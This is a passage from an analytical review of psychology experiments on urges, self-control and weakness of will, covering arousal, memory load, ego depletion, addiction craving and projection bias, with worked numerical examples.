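The objection is weaker than it looks, because the child's choice depends on how boring the wait is as well as on which sweet she prefers. Suppose she rates the sweet she can have now at 7 and the better one, which she must wait for, at 8, and the boredom of the remaining wait takes off half a point. Waiting is worth 7.5, so she should wait. If her rating of the better sweet falls to 7.3, she still likes it more, but waiting is now worth only 6.8. She can then judge that it is best to stop waiting without reversing her ranking of the sweets.

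These numbers are invented, and they show only that a small devaluation could be enough. To find out whether it was, an experimenter would have to ask the children, just before they gave up, whether waiting was still worth it, and rule out boredom as the cause of the devaluation, since boredom can make anything seem less worth waiting for.

### Answers given while aroused

In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) compared men's answers when calm with their answers when sexually aroused. Thirty-five male students at the University of California, Berkeley, answered questions in private on laptops. In the aroused condition, the men masturbated while looking at erotic photographs, and the laptop program accepted answers only while they rated their arousal at 75 or more out of 100. Twenty-four of the men answered in both conditions, at least a day apart, and the other 11 answered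 only when calm.

The men answered on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). These are the averages for some of the questions, slightly reworded:

| Question | Calm | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Can a woman still get pregnant if the man withdraws before ejaculating? | 92 | 92 |
| Can a good friend give you a sexually transmitted disease? | 86 | 89 |
| Does a condom interfere with spontaneity? | 58 | 73 |
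| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Would you use a condom even if the woman might change her mind while you fetched it? | 86 | 60 |
| Would you keep trying to have sex after your date said no? | 20 | 45 |

The aroused men knew as much about the risks as they did when calm, but said they were less likely to use a condom. Ariely and Loewenstein suggest that arousal leaves general knowledge intact and changes how men see the benefits and drawbacks of condoms, which would be a shift in judgment. But the last three questions are about what a man would do, not what he thinks best. A man might answer 60 because he had decided that fetching a condom wasn't worth the risk of losing the opportunity, or because he thought he should fetch one but doubted that he would.

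Arousal may also have made the men more frank without changing their views. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that the most embarrassing answers should then have changed most, but they changed about as much as the others. They acknowledge that they did not observe behaviour, studied only men and could not check how carefully the men followed the instructions at home.

Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, suggest that the results could arise because some of the aroused men answered carelessly, as they had to switch between three panels on the screen. Careless answers would average about 50. Across the questions where Ariely and Loewenstein expected arousal to raise the answers, the average was 36 when the men were calm and 53 when they were aroused. The answers about condom use also moved towards the middle. But carelessness should have pulled the answers about pregnancy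 and disease towards the middle too, and they stayed near 90.

In 2021, a journal retracted another paper co-authored by Dan Ariely over fabricated data. Ariely has denied fabricating the data, and the retraction doesn't show that anything is wrong with the 2006 study. But it is a strong reason to repeat the study independently and to rely on results from other laboratories where they exist.

Imhoff and Schmidt ran two such experiments in Germany, with 84 and 86 students. The students listened to erotic or neutral stories through headphones and then rated how likely they were to do various sexual and non-sexual things. Those who heard the erotic stories gave higher ratings for risky, unusual or coercive sexual behaviour, and the effect was similar in men and women. They didn't give higher ratings for misbehaviour unrelated to sex. Those ratings were also low to begin with, so they should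 have risen too if the erotic stories had just made students answer carelessly.

These results depend partly on Imhoff and Schmidt's decision to exclude 16 students from the first experiment and 19 from the second, either because the erotic stories hadn't aroused them or because they reported arousal after the neutral ones. With everyone included, the effect in the first experiment was weaker but still unlikely to be due to chance. In the second, a difference that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The exclusions also undo some of the benefit of random assignment, because only students aroused by the erotic stories remained in the aroused group, and such people may give bolder answers about sex even when calm.

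In a preliminary test, Imhoff and Schmidt asked people to answer as if they hardly cared what others thought, and the average on the sexual questions rose from about 35 to 41. So answers can rise because people are franker or less concerned with appearances, even if arousal hasn't changed what they judge best. Since arousal didn't affect the other answers, any extra frankness would have to be limited to sex.

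The thesis *Love on the Brain* repeated the comparison with 91 men and women, using explicit films and imagined romantic encounters. Arousal again affected their sexual decisions, but less than in the original study. Crosby et al. (2021) cite two other research groups who found that sexually aroused people were less inclined to use condoms. The effect therefore doesn't rest on Ariely and Loewenstein's data alone. However, its size is uncertain, and it concerns what people say they intend.

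### Urges that spread to other choices

Loewenstein's theory implies that a visceral factor makes people short-sighted only about what would relieve it, so a hungry person should choose between money now and money later much as anyone else would. Imhoff and Schmidt's results fit this, since arousal changed only the answers about sex. But Crosby et al. describe an experiment in which sexually aroused men and women took more risks at blackjack. Ariely and Loewenstein also mention in a footnote that the aroused men in their study tended to be more short-sighted and more willing to take risks with hypothetical money.

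Kim and Zauberman (2013) found a way an urge could change judgment. Sexual cues made future delays seem longer to people, and this made them more impatient for money. In Ainslie's formula with k at 0.5, a payment of 100 tomorrow is worth 100/1.5, or about 67, so a person would choose it over 60 today. If the day feels like a day and a half, the 100 is worth 100/1.75, or about 57, and she takes the 60.

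She would then sincerely judge that the money wasn't worth waiting for, and choose accordingly. The urge would have changed how long the delay felt to her, but not how she reasoned or how much she cared about the future. She therefore wouldn't find the mistake by checking her reasoning.

### Cake under a memory load

If people give in to urges because they don't think, being able to think more should help them resist. Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999), in *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, tested this by having 165 students choose between cake and fruit salad while remembering either two or seven digits. They told the students that the study was about memory, and questioned them about their choice afterwards. Fudenberg and Levine use this experiment to support rising costs of self-control.

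| With real desserts | Two digits | Seven digits |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the cake | 41% | 63% |
| Felt pull towards the cake (1 to 7) | 4.15 | 4.28 |
| Opinion of the cake's merits (1 to 7) | 3.24 | 3.06 |
| Thoughts reported about the choice | 3.54 | 2.30 |

Having more room to think changed how often people gave in, but it doesn't seem to have weakened the pull of the cake, which the two groups rated almost the same. They also rated the cake's merits about the same, and both groups rated the fruit salad's far higher, at about 6. The pull was weaker when the students saw only photographs, which may be why the longer number then made no difference to their choices.

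The memory task changed the choice without changing the opinion, which suggests defeat, but the ratings leave room for a change in judgment. Only one of the questions about merits asked whether each dessert was a wise or foolish choice. The others asked how healthy, beneficial and useful it was, and a student could rate the cake as unhealthy and still judge it the better choice that afternoon. The students also gave their ratings after choosing, and the averages combine those who took the cake with those who didn't.

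A follow-up result suggests that the urge did not defeat people's judgment. In a similar experiment, Shiv and Fedorikhin asked people who had chosen between cake and fruit salad while memorizing a number whether they wanted to change their minds. About 90% of those who had picked the cake said no, no different from those who had picked the fruit salad. If the urge had defeated their judgment, more of them might have switched. They may have judged the cake best all along, come to think so to justify their choice, or simply still wanted it.

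In a second experiment with 69 students, the memory task affected only those who described themselves as impulsive. Among them, 84% of those remembering seven digits chose the cake, compared with 40% of those remembering two. Among the less impulsive students, the figures were 38% and 37%. Each of the four groups had only about 17 people, so a few different choices would have changed the percentages a lot.

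Shiv and Fedorikhin's explanation is that less impulsive people have often thought about the consequences of such choices before, so the relevant considerations come to mind easily. If so, a person's earlier reasoning can protect her decision even when she cannot reason at the time. This would help explain how someone can keep a resolution by remembering her reasons without going through them again.

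Other attempts to influence choices with memory tasks have had mixed results. Kessler and Meier (2014) report an experiment in which people who memorized nine letters gave away $1.12 on average, compared with $0.51 for those who memorized three. One of four repetitions produced the same pattern. In the other three, the people who memorized nine letters gave less. Studies of how mental load affects eating have also had conflicting results, sometimes when they used the same kind of task.

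*The effects of food advertising and cognitive load on food choices* gives the cake experiment some support. Food advertisements led people under a heavy mental load to choose 107 more unhealthy calories. The increase among people under a light load was 34, which could easily be due to chance. But the study had only 351 participants, and both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could also be due to chance.

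A more recent study tested the related idea that some ways of making decisions use up self-control. FORRT's *Self-Regulatory Strength and Consumers' Relinquishment of Decision Control*, an entry in an online record of replications, reports that Vargo and colleagues repeated a 2011 study of this idea in 2025 and found that how people had made their earlier decisions had no effect on which dessert they preferred. None of these studies directly repeats the cake experiment, but they are a reason not to put much weight on its exact figures.

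### Urges that enter while a judgment is forming

In the cases so far, an urge either changes a judgment or defeats one that stays the same. An urge might also influence a judgment while it is forming. *Seeing Through the Heart's Eye* proposes that when the information a person has to combine provokes a feeling, that feeling becomes an input to her deliberate reasoning.

Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend introduced in 1993, offers one account of how this could work. Sripada used a version of it to explain how people put values together as their attention moves between features. For a choice between cake and salad, a simple form is:

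P(t + 1) = sP(t) + V(t + 1)

Here P is how far the person leans towards the cake at a given moment, and s is the share of that leaning she keeps from one moment to the next. V is the cake's advantage on the feature she is attending to, which is negative if the salad is better there. She takes the cake if P rises to a threshold and the salad if P falls equally far below zero.

Her current needs affect how often she attends to each feature. Suppose the cake is 4 points better on taste and the salad is 4 points better on health. If she attends to taste 30% of the time, V averages 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 4, or −1.6, and she will usually choose the salad. If hunger raises that share to 60%, V averages +0.8 and she will usually choose the cake, even though she still thinks it is as tasty and as unhealthy as before.

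This could explain why the experiments are so hard to interpret. If someone asked her how healthy the cake was, she would give the same answer whether or not she was hungry, so hunger would seem to have defeated her judgment. But if the question were which dessert was best, she would presumably compare the desserts as she does when choosing, and hunger would change her answer.

Different features of an option may also begin to affect a choice at different times. Nicolette Sullivan and colleagues (2015) tracked how people moved a computer mouse when choosing between two foods. On average, taste began to affect the mouse's path about a fifth of a second earlier than health did. People whose movements were affected by health relatively late tended to show less self-control in their choices.

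An invented example shows why a head start could matter. Suppose that taste moves a person 2 points towards the cake at every step, while health moves her 3 points towards the salad, but only from the fourth step on. The points add up, so after three steps she is 6 points towards the cake. If her threshold is 5, she has already chosen the cake before health counts. If it is 10, health then pulls her back by a net 1 point at each step, and she eventually chooses the salad.

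With the lower threshold, she acts before she has taken everything into account, so the urge neither changes a finished judgment nor defeats one. She resembles Sripada's Mack, who ran from a dog before he had thought about it. A fifth of a second can matter when someone grabs a snack, but it can't explain why a person gives in after arguing with herself for ten minutes. That would need a different explanation, such as attention that keeps returning to the cake.

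### What a person says she judges best

Explicit reasoning makes a difference in some of these experiments, but having the right beliefs isn't enough. The men in Ariely and Loewenstein's study knew the risks equally well whether aroused or calm, but said they were less likely to use a condom when aroused. Shiv and Fedorikhin's students had, on average, nearly the same low opinion of the cake's merits whether they were remembering a short number or a long one, but more of those remembering the long number chose the cake. The difference was in whether people used these beliefs when choosing, or in how much weight they gave them.

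Directly asking people what they judge best while an urge is active, which seems the simplest test, may change their judgment. Someone who was about to order a burger without thinking has to think in order to reply, so she may report a judgment she has only just formed and would not have made if no one had asked.

People may also be wrong about why they make their choices. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, say that people have little or no introspective access to the automatic processes that carry out much of the brain's work. Loewenstein describes research by Robert Zajonc in which people came to like things merely because they had seen them more often. Unaware of this, they readily explained their preferences by the features of the things themselves. Someone who takes the cake because it is in front of her might likewise say, sincerely, that she judged it a fair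 reward for a hard week.

Loewenstein also describes a woman who had gained over a hundred pounds since brain surgery. At lunchtime she told an examiner that she wasn't hungry and didn't want steak. Minutes later she saw other patients eating, pushed them aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. When the examiner asked her again, she gave the same answers. Few people have such an injury, so the case shows only that a person's behaviour can completely contradict what she reports.

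Even an accurate self-report can be ambiguous. A woman who says "I know I shouldn't" as she orders a burger instead of a salad may mean that the salad is better, that most people would say it is, or, as Davidson would argue, only that her reasons favour it on balance. Asking her more about her reasons would not prove him wrong, because on his account she can say that they favour the salad and still judge the burger better.

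To rely less on what she says, an experimenter could offer to have the kitchen take the burger off the menu while she craves it. If she accepts, she probably still judges the salad better, which would mean the craving hasn't changed her mind. If she refuses, the experimenter learns much less, because the craving could make her refuse against her judgment, just as it could make her order the burger.

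## Resisting urges in daily life and in addiction

Most of these experiments present a person with one temptation, once. In ordinary life people feel many urges in a week, and they can avoid some temptations. Researchers have to follow people through their days to find out how often they act on urges they are trying to resist.

### A week of desires

Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, gave pocket devices to adults, most of them students, in and around Würzburg, Germany, and obtained data from 205. The devices beeped seven times a day for a week. At each beep, people reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, how strong it was, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat, sleep or drink. The median desire had lasted between 16 and 20 minutes.

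People tried to resist 42% of these desires. They acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't try to resist and 17% of those they did, so roughly one attempt in six failed. The true failure rate may be higher, because someone who was still resisting at the beep could have given in later. It may also be lower, because a dieter who ate one square of chocolate and put the rest away counted as having acted on her desire.

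The researchers estimated that when people tried to resist a desire, they gave in to 11% of the weakest desires and 26% of the strongest. When people didn't try to resist, the strength of the desire made no difference to whether they acted on it. This makes sense if nothing opposes an unresisted desire, since even a mild wish for coffee would then be enough for someone to make it. But the findings don't show whether people resist with willpower or with a rival desire, because a stronger urge would be harder to resist either way.

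When people tried to resist desires they had rated "irresistible", the top of the strength scale, they succeeded about three times in four. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that truly irresistible desires are quite uncommon. That may be right, but some people probably used the label to mean "very strong", and others may not have tried to resist desires they expected to give in to. Fewer than one desire in twenty was for tobacco, so the study provides little evidence about addiction.

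Success also depended on circumstances. Among people who had drunk heavily, trying to resist lowered the rate of acting on a desire only from 66% to 55%. People were less likely to try to resist a desire when others around them were acting on it, and more likely to give in if they did try.

People who scored high on questionnaires about self-control resisted their desires less often than others, and no more successfully. Their desires were weaker and conflicted less with their goals. They might just have been untroubled by desires that would worry other people, so the researchers asked 69 outsiders how problematic each kind of desire usually is. People with high scores had fewer desires of the problematic kinds, though the correlation was small. Wenzel et al. (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, combined four datasets on 559 people and likewise found that those with high scores had fewer conflicts,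 and that they were selective about which desires they indulged.

### Meeting fewer temptations

If self-controlled people mostly avoid temptation, effortful resistance may contribute little to what they achieve. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht tested this in *What's So Great About Self-Control?* (2017) with 159 first-year students at McGill University. Each student named four goals for the term, such as learning French. The students answered questions on their phones about their desires five times a day for a week, and 107 of them rated their progress at the end of the term. The researchers measured temptation by multiplying a desire's strength by its conflict with the student's goals, and self-control by how hard the student had tried to resist.

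Milyavskaya and Inzlicht found that students who reported stronger temptations made less progress on their goals overall. How hard the students tried to resist did not predict their progress, and a statistical comparison favoured a model without this effect by about 24 to 1. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht conclude that people should remove temptations from their surroundings instead of trying to increase their self-control.

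This advice goes further than the evidence. If temptations get in the way of goals, a student should make more progress on the goals for which she faces fewer temptations, but the researchers found no such pattern. Some other difference between the students may therefore explain the result. Differences between students also accounted for only 9% of the variation in progress. The rest was between goals, and neither temptation nor effort explained it.

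Trying hard also doesn't mean succeeding, since a student may try hardest when she is about to give in. The researchers report that the results were mostly similar when they counted successful resistance instead, which partly answers this objection. The British Psychological Society adds that the study relied entirely on students' own reports. A discouraged student might exaggerate her temptations and underrate her progress.

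*Self-control in daily life* examined the strategies people use against everyday temptations. It found that these strategies work about equally well, and that using more than one works best.

### Whether willpower runs out

Roy Baumeister, one of Hofmann's co-authors, has long defended the theory that resistance fails because self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Psychologists call the resulting state ego depletion. In a well-known 1998 experiment, people who had to eat radishes while freshly baked chocolate cookies sat in front of them gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle than people who could eat the cookies.

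By 2010 psychologists had run about 200 tests of this kind. A meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a random person who had just used self-control would do worse than a random person who hadn't about 67% of the time.

Published experiments can exaggerate an effect if failed ones are never reported. In 2016 Hagger and colleagues reported a replication by 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants and a plan fixed in advance. It used a procedure adapted from an experiment by Sripada and two colleagues, and the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the first task, looking for the letter "e" in words, had not required participants to overcome a habit. Vohs then led another test in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants,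 using different procedures. It found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, again too small to distinguish from zero. An effect of that size would put the comparison above at about 52%.

After these results, it is hard to argue that using self-control for a few minutes in a laboratory does much to weaken it afterward. Researchers still disagree about the effects of longer efforts and about why self-control flags. *Beyond Limited Resources*, a review written before the large replications, listed findings that were hard to reconcile with the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel suggest that after exerting self-control, people want gratification more and restraint less, but remain just as capable of self-control.

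Evidence from daily life is mixed. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) found that people who had resisted desires often and recently were less successful at resisting later the same day. But stress could also explain this pattern, since a stressful day could both bring more temptations and make people give in to them. Students in Milyavskaya and Inzlicht's study felt more mentally exhausted after a strong temptation even if they hadn't tried to resist it. A resource that only resistance uses up would not explain this exhaustion.

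The failed replications weaken one of Holton's arguments for treating willpower as a separate faculty, because he cited experiments in which it seemed to tire with use. The faculty could still exist without tiring quickly, just as eyesight doesn't run out after five minutes of reading. Holton also pointed out that people break resolutions more often when they are depressed or tired, and the replications didn't test those states. But if Inzlicht and Schmeichel are right, a tired smoker may give in because she now wants the cigarette more or cares less about her resolution, and her tiredness would then not be evidence for a separate faculty. Fudenberg and Levine also lose some support, since they used the same kind of experiment to argue that each additional bit of self-control is harder than the last.

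### Craving and later drug use

People with addictions often say that a craving made them relapse. These explanations are weak evidence because they come after the event and may be excuses. Better studies measure craving first and drug use later. A meta-analysis combined 656 results from 237 such studies, with 51,788 participants, covering felt cravings, bodily reactions to drug-related cues and exposure to those cues. Each one-unit increase in these measures was associated with about twice the odds of later drug use or relapse (an odds ratio of 2.05).

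This would raise a 20% chance of using a drug to about 34%. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished lowers the odds ratio to 1.31, which would raise the 20% to only about 25%. The average correlation was about 0.2, so these measures account for only about 4% of the variation in later use. The link was strongest for cravings that people reported in response to a cue, with an odds ratio of 3.01.

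Craving may cause drug use, but the correlation between them could have other explanations. Someone who expects to find cocaine at Saturday's party may crave it because she already intends to take it. Heavy users may also both crave more and relapse more. *Psychological factors predicting patients' risk of relapse*, a review of 45 studies, calls craving only a potential predictor of relapse, and names drug use at the start of a study as an important predictor of relapse to opioids.

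Some experiments avoid these problems by randomly showing people either drug-related or neutral cues. The drug-related cues increased later use. This shows that the cues had an effect, but not that the felt craving did, because experimenters can't assign cravings directly. A correlation also can't show whether anyone's craving was irresistible, or whether people who gave in still judged that they shouldn't.

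### Control that rarely fails

Holton and Berridge (2014) describe two camps in the debate about addiction. One holds that a brain disease takes away addicts' control over what they do, and the other that addicts make ordinary choices and can still exercise self-control. Addicts respond to ordinary incentives, which they could hardly do if their cravings were irresistible, as the first view implies. But many of them also sincerely try to stop and fail again and again, which is odd if, as on the second view, they only need to choose differently.

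In *Addiction and Fallibility* (2019), Sripada suggests instead that self-control, like other mental processes, is prone to occasional errors. An addict may be able to resist any single craving, and her control may rarely fail, but the cravings keep coming back and one failure is enough for a lapse. Similarly, a good typist can spell every word in a novel correctly but is unlikely to type the whole novel without a mistake.

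Suppose an addict has a 1% chance of giving in to each craving, and that the outcomes are independent. Her chance of resisting *n* cravings in a row is then:

P(no lapse) = 0.99ⁿ

Her chance of resisting all 200 cravings is about 13%, so she has an 87% chance of lapsing at least once. By the 69th craving, she is more likely than not to have lapsed. To keep the risk over 200 cravings below 10%, her chance of giving in to each one would have to be no more than about 1 in 1,900. The same arithmetic applies to the woman with the difficult manager. If she felt the urge to resign at every weekly meeting and had a 1% chance of giving in each time, she would have an 87% chance of resigning within four years.

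A single craving may contain many chances to fail. In *The atoms of self-control*, Sripada argues that self-control consists of small mental actions that regulate "response pulses", which are brief events such as attention jumping to a packet of cigarettes. Suppose that a smoker has a pulse every six seconds and fails to control one in a thousand. A 20-minute craving contains 200 pulses, so the chance that she fails to control at least one is 18%. For a 40-minute craving, the chance is 33%. Not every such failure would end in smoking, since she might only glance at the packet.

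The duration of a craving therefore matters as well as its strength. Noggle (2016) argues against explaining addiction by the strength of desire alone. A strong desire would explain why addicts seem compelled only if they couldn't resist it, and the evidence suggests they can. Explanations based on ego depletion work only if a craving lasts long enough to wear a person down, and Noggle treats this persistence as a dysfunction in its own right. Sripada's argument also depends on cravings that last or return, but it doesn't require self-control to tire, so the failed replications of ego depletion don't undermine it.

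### When one outcome affects the next

Real cravings are unlikely to be independent. People differ in how reliable their self-control is, bad days bring several failures together, and cravings may weaken after months without the drug. Here are some invented possibilities for a series of 200 cravings:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one lapse |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a 1% chance of failing each time | 87% |
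| Half the people fail 0.1% of the time and half fail 1.9% of the time | 58% |
| Ten cravings a day; each day has a one-in-ten chance of being bad, with a 10% risk per craving, and other days carry no risk | 74% |
| The risk starts at 1% and halves after every 50 cravings | 61% |
| Ten cravings a day; the risk climbs from 1% to 1.9% during each day | 95% |

In the second and third rows, the average risk per craving is still 1%, but the lapses are bunched together, so some people have several and more people have none. In the second row, someone who has resisted 100 cravings probably belongs to the reliable half, so the average risk for such people at the next craving is only about 0.35%. The last row shows what would happen if resisting did tire people during the day.

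The exact formula replaces the fixed 1% with a separate risk for each craving:

P(no lapse) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Here h₁ is the risk of giving in to the first craving, h₂ is the risk of giving in to the second after resisting the first, and so on. If each of these risks is at least 1%, the chance of a lapse within 200 cravings is at least 87%, whether or not the outcomes are independent. So Sripada has to assume that the risk stays high enough among people who have resisted every craving so far, but not that the outcomes are independent. Many people give up a drug for good, so for them either the risk or the number of cravings must eventually fall.

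The assumption that failures of self-control are independent is even harder to defend within a single lapse. Accepting a cigarette takes a moment, but buying heroin may take a phone call, a visit to a cash machine and a bus ride, and self-control could stop the person at any point. If self-control had an independent 1% chance of failing at each of five steps, it would fail at all five only once in ten billion attempts, so isolated slips cannot explain a planned relapse.

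A judgment shift could connect these failures. Once an addict thinks that one more time won't matter, she no longer sees the bus ride as a mistake to correct. In a 2021 paper, Sripada himself attributes impaired control in addiction to both cognitive distortions and unreliable self-control. The philosopher Neil Levy, a contributor to Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, models weakness of will in general on the judgment shifts of addicts. If distorted thinking accounts for most of what happens in a planned relapse, the fallibility argument mainly explains how the relapse begins.

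### Whether craving compels

Pickard (2024) describes a long-standing view that drug cravings differ in kind from cravings for food or company because they compel people to act. Dill and Holton (2014) deny this difference in kind in *The Addict in Us all*. They adopt Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's theory that addictive desires resemble many ordinary ones but arise differently, which affects their strength.

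If cravings above a certain strength compel people, attempts to resist them should almost always fail. If self-control is only fallible, most attempts should succeed even against the strongest cravings, and how often people give in should depend on the number of cravings as well as their strength. Hofmann's figures for everyday desires fit the second prediction, since people who tried to resist a desire they called irresistible usually succeeded. The modest link between craving and later drug use also suggests that people often resist. But both results are averages, so they could conceal a minority of addicts whose cravings really are irresistible.

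Some philosophers think that a craving can compel without being irresistible. Henden (2013) points out that critics of the compulsion view often infer that addicts must be weak-willed rather than compelled, since they can resist their cravings. Henden argues that compulsion doesn't require irresistible desires, in which case the inference fails.

Gorman, in *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, proposes another way to distinguish the two. A person is weak-willed if, on reflection, she would give some weight to acting on her desire for a purpose other than getting rid of it, and compelled if she would not. A smoker who gives in partly for the pleasure of the cigarette is weak-willed, while one who only wants the craving to stop is compelled. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would count as compelled if he saw no reason to take the drug except to end his craving, even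 if he could have resisted the craving.

This is compatible with Sripada's argument, because two smokers could each give in to one craving in a hundred, one through weakness and the other through compulsion. But Gorman's test gives an odd result for Quinn's man, who turns on radios without wanting to hear anything. If he does it only to get rid of the urge, he is compelled according to the test, even when the urge is faint enough to resist easily. It is more natural to say he gave in to a silly urge, which suggests that whether a desire compels someone still depends partly on how hard it is to resist.

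## Decisions that outlast the urge

An urge that a person could easily resist can still have lasting effects, even if she usually reasons well. It may tip a nearly balanced decision or lead her to do something she can't undo.

### Close decisions

People don't always choose the option they value more, because their attention wanders and their estimates vary from moment to moment. A common formula for noisy choice makes the chance of choosing an option depend on how much better or worse it is than the alternative. For the woman with the difficult manager, it could be:

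P(resign) = 1 / (1 + e^((gap − urge) / noise))

The gap is how much more she values staying than resigning when she is calm. The urge is the value that the pull temporarily adds to resigning, and the noise measures how loosely her choices follow her values. These invented figures assume a noise of 0.5 and an urge worth 1:

| Gap in favour of staying | Chance of resigning without the urge | Chance with the urge |
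|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 83% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% |

The urge raises her chance of resigning by 10 percentage points when the gap is 2, and by 43 points when it is 0.2. But by her calm values, it does more harm when the gap is 2, because the expected loss it adds is about 0.2 (10% of 2), compared with less than 0.1 (43% of 0.2).

Making her choices follow her values more closely wouldn't always protect her. Suppose she cuts the noise to 0.1. The urge will hardly ever make her resign if the gap is 2, but if the gap is 0.2, it raises her chance of resigning from 12% to almost 100%. She can protect a close decision only by keeping the urge out of the values she compares.

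### Picking and choosing

Sometimes a person's reasons don't favour one of her options over the others. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser say that she then *picks* rather than *chooses*. Cass Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition of choosing as taking one option because one prefers it to the others. In Ullmann-Margalit's example, a shopper faces a row of Campbell's soup cans. If she feels drawn to the can on the left, she has no reason to resist.

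A shopper who takes the left-hand can of soup because of an urge may not be picking it. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from selecting on the basis of a brute desire and from tossing a coin. On that view, she would be selecting on a desire instead of picking, though she would still go home with the same soup.

The woman's decision differs from the shopper's even if she can't say whether staying or leaving is better. A truly indifferent shopper would choose whichever can was a penny cheaper. But an extra £50 a year might leave the woman just as undecided, which suggests her options are hard to compare rather than equally good. She could still learn something by thinking longer or talking to people who have left, and she loses that chance if an urge ends her deliberation.

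In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit argues that standard decision theory applies mainly to medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. Big decisions, in her sense, transform the person who makes them. If leaving changed what the woman cared about, she might be glad she left, but she might have been just as glad if she had stayed. An urge could then determine which of two different lives she led, even if neither was clearly better.

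### Choices made in advance

An urge can also affect what people choose for a time when they won't feel it. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free snack that they would receive a week later. The employees could choose healthy snacks (apples and bananas) or unhealthy ones (chocolate bars, crisps and borrelnoten, a salty nut snack).

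Some employees chose in the late afternoon, when most people would be hungry, and others just after lunch. Half of each group expected their snack in the late afternoon and half just after lunch. A week later, the researchers came back and let everyone choose again. This gave four groups of 50:

| When choosing in advance | When receiving the snack | Chose an unhealthy snack in advance | Took one on the day |
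|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Sated | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Sated | 42% | 82% |
| Sated | Sated | 26% | 70% |

(The last column follows from the numbers who changed their minds. One of the paper's tables implies 44% instead of 42%, a difference of one person.)

People who expected their snack in the late afternoon chose unhealthy ones more often, so they made some allowance for how hungry they would be. Their hunger when choosing also mattered, although it would be gone long before the snack arrived. Of those who chose while hungry, 60% ordered something unhealthy, compared with 41% of those who had just eaten. Tiredness in the late afternoon may have contributed to this difference.

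The people in the first row were about equally hungry both times, yet more of them took an unhealthy snack when they could eat it immediately, so timing had an effect separate from hunger. Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, and so demand self-control of themselves later but not now. They don't think these people had failed to predict what they would want.

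Because people could choose again on the day, their hunger a week earlier had little effect on what they took. Of those who had ordered while hungry, 87% took an unhealthy snack, compared with 79% of those who had ordered after lunch, a difference that could well be due to chance. The earlier hunger would have had its full effect only if the researchers had held people to their orders.

### Projection bias

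Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, use these results to support a general theory. They think people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much, so they expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones too closely. The simplest version of their model is:

Predicted value = (1 − α) × true future value + α × value in the present state

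If α is 0, the person predicts correctly, and if it is 1, she expects to go on feeling as she does now. Suppose that when the woman is calm, staying in her job is worth 1 a month more to her than leaving, but when she is angry, it seems worth 3 a month less. If α is 0.4, then while angry she predicts that in the calm months ahead, staying will be worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3), or −0.6, a month relative to leaving. So she resigns for the sake of her future. She need not be impatient, as the people in Ainslie's and Laibson's models are, and she may reason well from her mistaken forecast.

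Loewenstein and colleagues also cite a study of heroin addicts receiving buprenorphine as treatment for their addiction. They chose between money and an extra dose they would get five days later. Those who chose just before getting that day's dose valued the extra dose almost twice as highly as those who chose just after.

People make such mistakes even about hunger, which is about as familiar as any state could be, so experience may not be enough to correct them. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people making offers on behalf of buyers at first underestimated how attached owners were to an object. They improved over five rounds with feedback, then made the same mistake with a new object. Still, people follow rules such as never shopping on an empty stomach, so they may sometimes guard against the bias without being able to correct their forecasts.

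### A decision as a precedent

A decision made under a brief emotion might also influence later decisions by changing what the person believes about herself. In *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*, Andrade and Ariely report an experiment in which students played three games for real money. The first was an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything.

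Before this game, some of the students who would receive offers watched a film clip in which an arrogant boss fires an employee, who smashes the firm's architectural models. The others watched a clip from the comedy *Friends*. Both groups then described a related experience of their own. The receivers didn't know that the proposers could offer only $2.50 or $7.50. 93% of proposers offered $2.50, which left 51 receivers with an unfair offer. Among these receivers, 73% of those who had seen the angry clip rejected the offer, compared with 40% of those who had seen *Friends*.

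The students then spent about 20 minutes on a task with neutral pictures, and afterward the two groups gave similar ratings of how angry and how happy they felt. In a second ultimatum game, the former receivers made the offers. The angry group kept $5.80 on average, and the happy group kept $6.50. In the third game, the other player had to accept whatever they offered. The angry group kept $7.00 on average and the happy group $8.00, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

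Lingering anger is an unlikely explanation, because anger tends to make people less generous. Andrade and Ariely propose two others. A student who rejected the unfair offer, unaware that the film had influenced her, might infer that she cared about fairness and then try to act consistently. Or she might assume that other people would also reject unfair offers, and make a fair one to be safe. Only the consistency explanation predicts fairer offers in the third game, where nobody could reject anything, so the result tentatively supports it.

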